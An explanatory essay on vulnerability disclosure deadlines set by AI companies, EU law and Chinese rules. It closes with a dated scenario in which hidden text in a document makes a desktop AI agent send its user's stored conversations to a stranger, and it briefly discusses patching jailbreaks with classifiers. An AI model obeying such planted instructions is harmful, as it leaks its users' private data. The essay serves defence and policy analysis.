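AI companies now also send vulnerability reports, because their models find large numbers of faults in other people's software. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced much shorter deadlines for the makers and volunteer maintainers who receive its reports. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, set the old and new figures side by side:

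| What happens | Reports sent in 2026 | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a high or critical vulnerability | After 90 days | After 30 days |
| Anthropic publishes any other vulnerability | After 90 days | After 45 days |
| Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Anthropic releases full technical details once a patch exists | After 45 days | After 30 days |
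| Anthropic publishes a vulnerability that attackers are already using | After 7 days | After 7 days |

A maintainer who receives a report of a critical vulnerability on 31 December 2026 has until 31 March 2027, but if the same report arrives a day later, the deadline is 31 January 2027.

Anthropic's reason is that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The old 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that a vulnerability would probably stay private for months, because two people seldom found the same one. Anthropic says it now sees such rediscoveries more often, but it has not published a rate.

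If other people had a 2% chance of finding a given vulnerability each month, it would stay secret through a 90-day embargo about 94% of the time. If the monthly chance were 20%, it would stay secret through a 90-day embargo about 51% of the time and through a 30-day embargo about 80% of the time.

In at least one prominent case, the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a serious flaw in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Another company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. The coordinated response took two months, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). Responders had to test the fix, prepare the companies that distribute PHP and bring in several governments before telling everyone else. The case supports Anthropic's premise about rediscovery and shows that 30 days can be tight.

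By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports were presumably recent, and some maintainers may have fixed bugs without telling Anthropic. Even so, a deadline that expires before most patches exist would give attackers a list of unpatched vulnerabilities. At a rediscovery rate of 20% a month, four out of five of those vulnerabilities would still have been secret when Anthropic published them.

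The shorter deadline protects people only if it makes patches arrive sooner or if the public notice helps users defend themselves without a patch. Research on older software suggests that deadlines do make software makers work faster, but the evidence is weaker for an unpaid volunteer with 40 open reports than for a software company with a reputation to protect. Anthropic tries to help by including a suggested patch where it can and by agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

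Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also sets out several ways to relax the deadline. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run power stations. It generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer who rates a bug as medium gets 45 days instead of 30. A maintainer could underrate a bug to gain time, though Anthropic can make exceptions.

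OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is more flexible. It sets no strict timeline, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the maker's consent. OpenAI may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the vulnerability or the maker has not acted with appropriate diligence. This suits difficult repairs, but it gives makers no date to plan around, and a vague threat to publish puts less pressure on slow makers than a fixed deadline would. By October 2026 OpenAI was asking the industry how long disclosure periods should be.

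#### The deadline Anthropic does not set for itself

Anthropic's 30-day period applies to vulnerabilities it reports to others. Outsiders who report vulnerabilities to Anthropic must wait for its written confirmation before they publish, and there is no time limit on that wait.

Some difference may be justified, because Anthropic often sends a maintainer a suggested patch, while outsiders can't usually see the code behind Claude's website. Also, when Anthropic repairs its own servers, its customers have nothing to install. But if other people's models are likely to rediscover a bug in a volunteer's project within months, they are likely to rediscover one in Anthropic's products too. Google's vulnerability-hunting team, Project Zero, has long applied its 90-day limit to Google's own products, so a large company can follow the rule it imposes on others. Anthropic should give finders a default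 date, with the same extensions it offers maintainers.

### Why a classifier repair needs different dates

Fixing a jailbreak can be much faster than fixing software, or much slower. The fix is faster to deliver because the developer changes a classifier on its own servers and every user gets the new version at once. Anthropic leaves 30 days between a patch and the publication of full technical details so that users can install the patch, but a hosted chatbot doesn't need this delay.

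But updating a classifier seldom ends the problem, and it can make the classifier block more harmless requests. Suppose a classifier checks ten million harmless requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, or 10,000. When a dangerous jailbreak is reported, engineers could set the classifier to block far more readily and stop most uses of the jailbreak the same day. If that raised the false alarm rate to 0.5%, the classifier would block 40,000 more harmless requests every day. The company might accept that for a week, but it would then need a more precise classifier, which takes time to train and test. In describing its severity scale, Anthropic acknowledges that some jailbreaks exploit a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch.

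A single deadline for a fix therefore makes little sense. A developer could set one deadline for an emergency block, within hours or days depending on the danger, and another for the better classifier. After deploying the classifier, it would tell the finder how often the attack still works. The Fable 5 repair in June took about two weeks while a government waited for it, which gives a rough idea of how fast a well-resourced company can work under pressure.

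The finder can still publish on the original date if the better classifier is late, as long as they leave out the prompt, much as Transluce's 60-day policy allows.

### The legal deadlines

Most of the deadlines so far are voluntary. A few laws set their own, which start when somebody finds a vulnerability, when an attacker uses one, or when harm occurs, depending on the law.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

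The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or a network. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and apply to products already on the market. Most of its other requirements, including the duty to have a disclosure policy, start on 11 December 2027. *Policy Pulse* advised manufacturers to have a working policy by 11 September 2026.

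Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning those for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited them in a system without the owner's permission. After becoming aware of one, a manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Severe incidents that affect a product's security have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

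A desktop coding agent or a chatbot's phone app is fairly clearly a product under the Act. The developer's servers count as part of the product if the app needs them to perform one of its functions, as a chatbot app plainly does. A chatbot available only through a web browser probably falls outside the Act, because the Act does not generally treat websites or online services as products. Whether a server fault is reportable could therefore depend on whether the company also offers an app.

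Good-faith testing does not trigger the legal deadline, because the finder isn't a malicious actor. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a crime is malicious and lacks the developer's permission, but it is unclear whether regulators would treat the weakness as a cybersecurity vulnerability when nobody's data or device is affected. Using a planted instruction to steal a user's files through an agent fits the definition much better.

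#### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 sets specific deadlines for these reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines, and Meta declined to sign.

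The deadlines run from the day a signatory learns that its model was involved in the incident. The first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

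The code is voluntary, but the underlying duty is legally binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. A jailbreak report alone would not trigger any of these deadlines. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI described something that could have caused a catastrophe, but as far as anyone knows, it had not harmed anyone.

#### China's vulnerability rules

The reporting deadline starts earliest under China's rules, which three government bodies issued in July 2021 and which took effect that September. A company that supplies network products in China must report a vulnerability in them to the industry ministry's platform within two days, regardless of whether an attacker has used it or a patch exists.

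The rules also bar finders from publishing before the maker has a patch, unless the maker and the authorities agree, and from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A researcher in China who found one vulnerability in five companies' agents could apparently tell each maker about its own product, but could not send the details to CERT/CC. The two-day limit comes from the 2021 rules, while amendments to the underlying Cybersecurity Law raised penalties from January 2026. The 2021 rules predate modern chatbots, and it is uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability in a network product.

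Reporting vulnerabilities to a government early creates the kind of central store that Moussouris warned about, and the government's own hackers may use it too. The Cyber Resilience Act creates a similar store, but only of vulnerabilities that at least one attacker already knows about.

### A report filed on Monday 7 December 2026

Suppose a company sells a desktop AI agent in Europe and China. Like Anthropic, it promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, and it has signed the code of practice. At 10 a.m. on Monday 7 December, a finder reports that text hidden in a document can make the agent send its user's stored conversations to a stranger.

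Staff reproduce the attack on Tuesday. At 3 p.m. on Wednesday they find in the logs that a criminal has already used it to steal the conversations of 200 European customers. The company releases an update on Friday 18 December. These are the dates:

| Due | What the company owes | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 9 December | Report to China's industry ministry | The company learns of the vulnerability on Monday |
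| Thursday 10 December | Acknowledgement to the finder | The report arrives on Monday |
| Thursday 10 December, 3 p.m. | Early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act | Staff learn on Wednesday that a criminal has used the vulnerability |
| Saturday 12 December, 3 p.m. | Fuller notification under the same Act | The same discovery |
| Saturday 12 December, 3 p.m. | Notice to the data-protection regulator under the GDPR as adopted | Staff learn of the personal data breach |
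| Monday 14 December | First report under the code of practice, if the theft counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | Staff learn that the model was involved |
| No date | Repair | The company has promised only to act promptly |
| Friday 1 January 2027 | Final report under the Cyber Resilience Act | The update is available on 18 December |
| No date | Permission for the finder to publish | The company decides |

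The deadlines set in hours include weekends, so someone has to be at work on Saturday. The final report is due on a public holiday, so the EU's general rule on time limits would move the deadline to Monday 4 January.

The finder could set a publication date instead of waiting. A 60-day deadline, counted from the report, would fall on Friday 5 February 2027, and the traditional 90-day deadline on Sunday 7 March. Publishing on either date without the company's consent would break a policy copied from Anthropic's, and the finder might lose the legal protection that policy offers.

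In this example, if staff had not searched the logs for other victims on Wednesday, the European deadlines would not have started running then, and the company would have seemed comfortably on time. When a legal deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an attack, a careless company gets longer than a careful one, unless the regulator asks when the company should have known. The first assessment of a report should therefore include a search for earlier attacks, though no company mentioned here promises one.

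Suppose the finder had instead sent a universal jailbreak at the same hour, and nobody had yet used it to hurt anyone. None of the European deadlines in the table would apply, and the Chinese one might not either. If the company also excluded jailbreaks from its bounty, as Anthropic does, its promise to reply by Thursday might not apply. The finder could then have no date by which to expect a response, even though the jailbreak might be the more dangerous fault.
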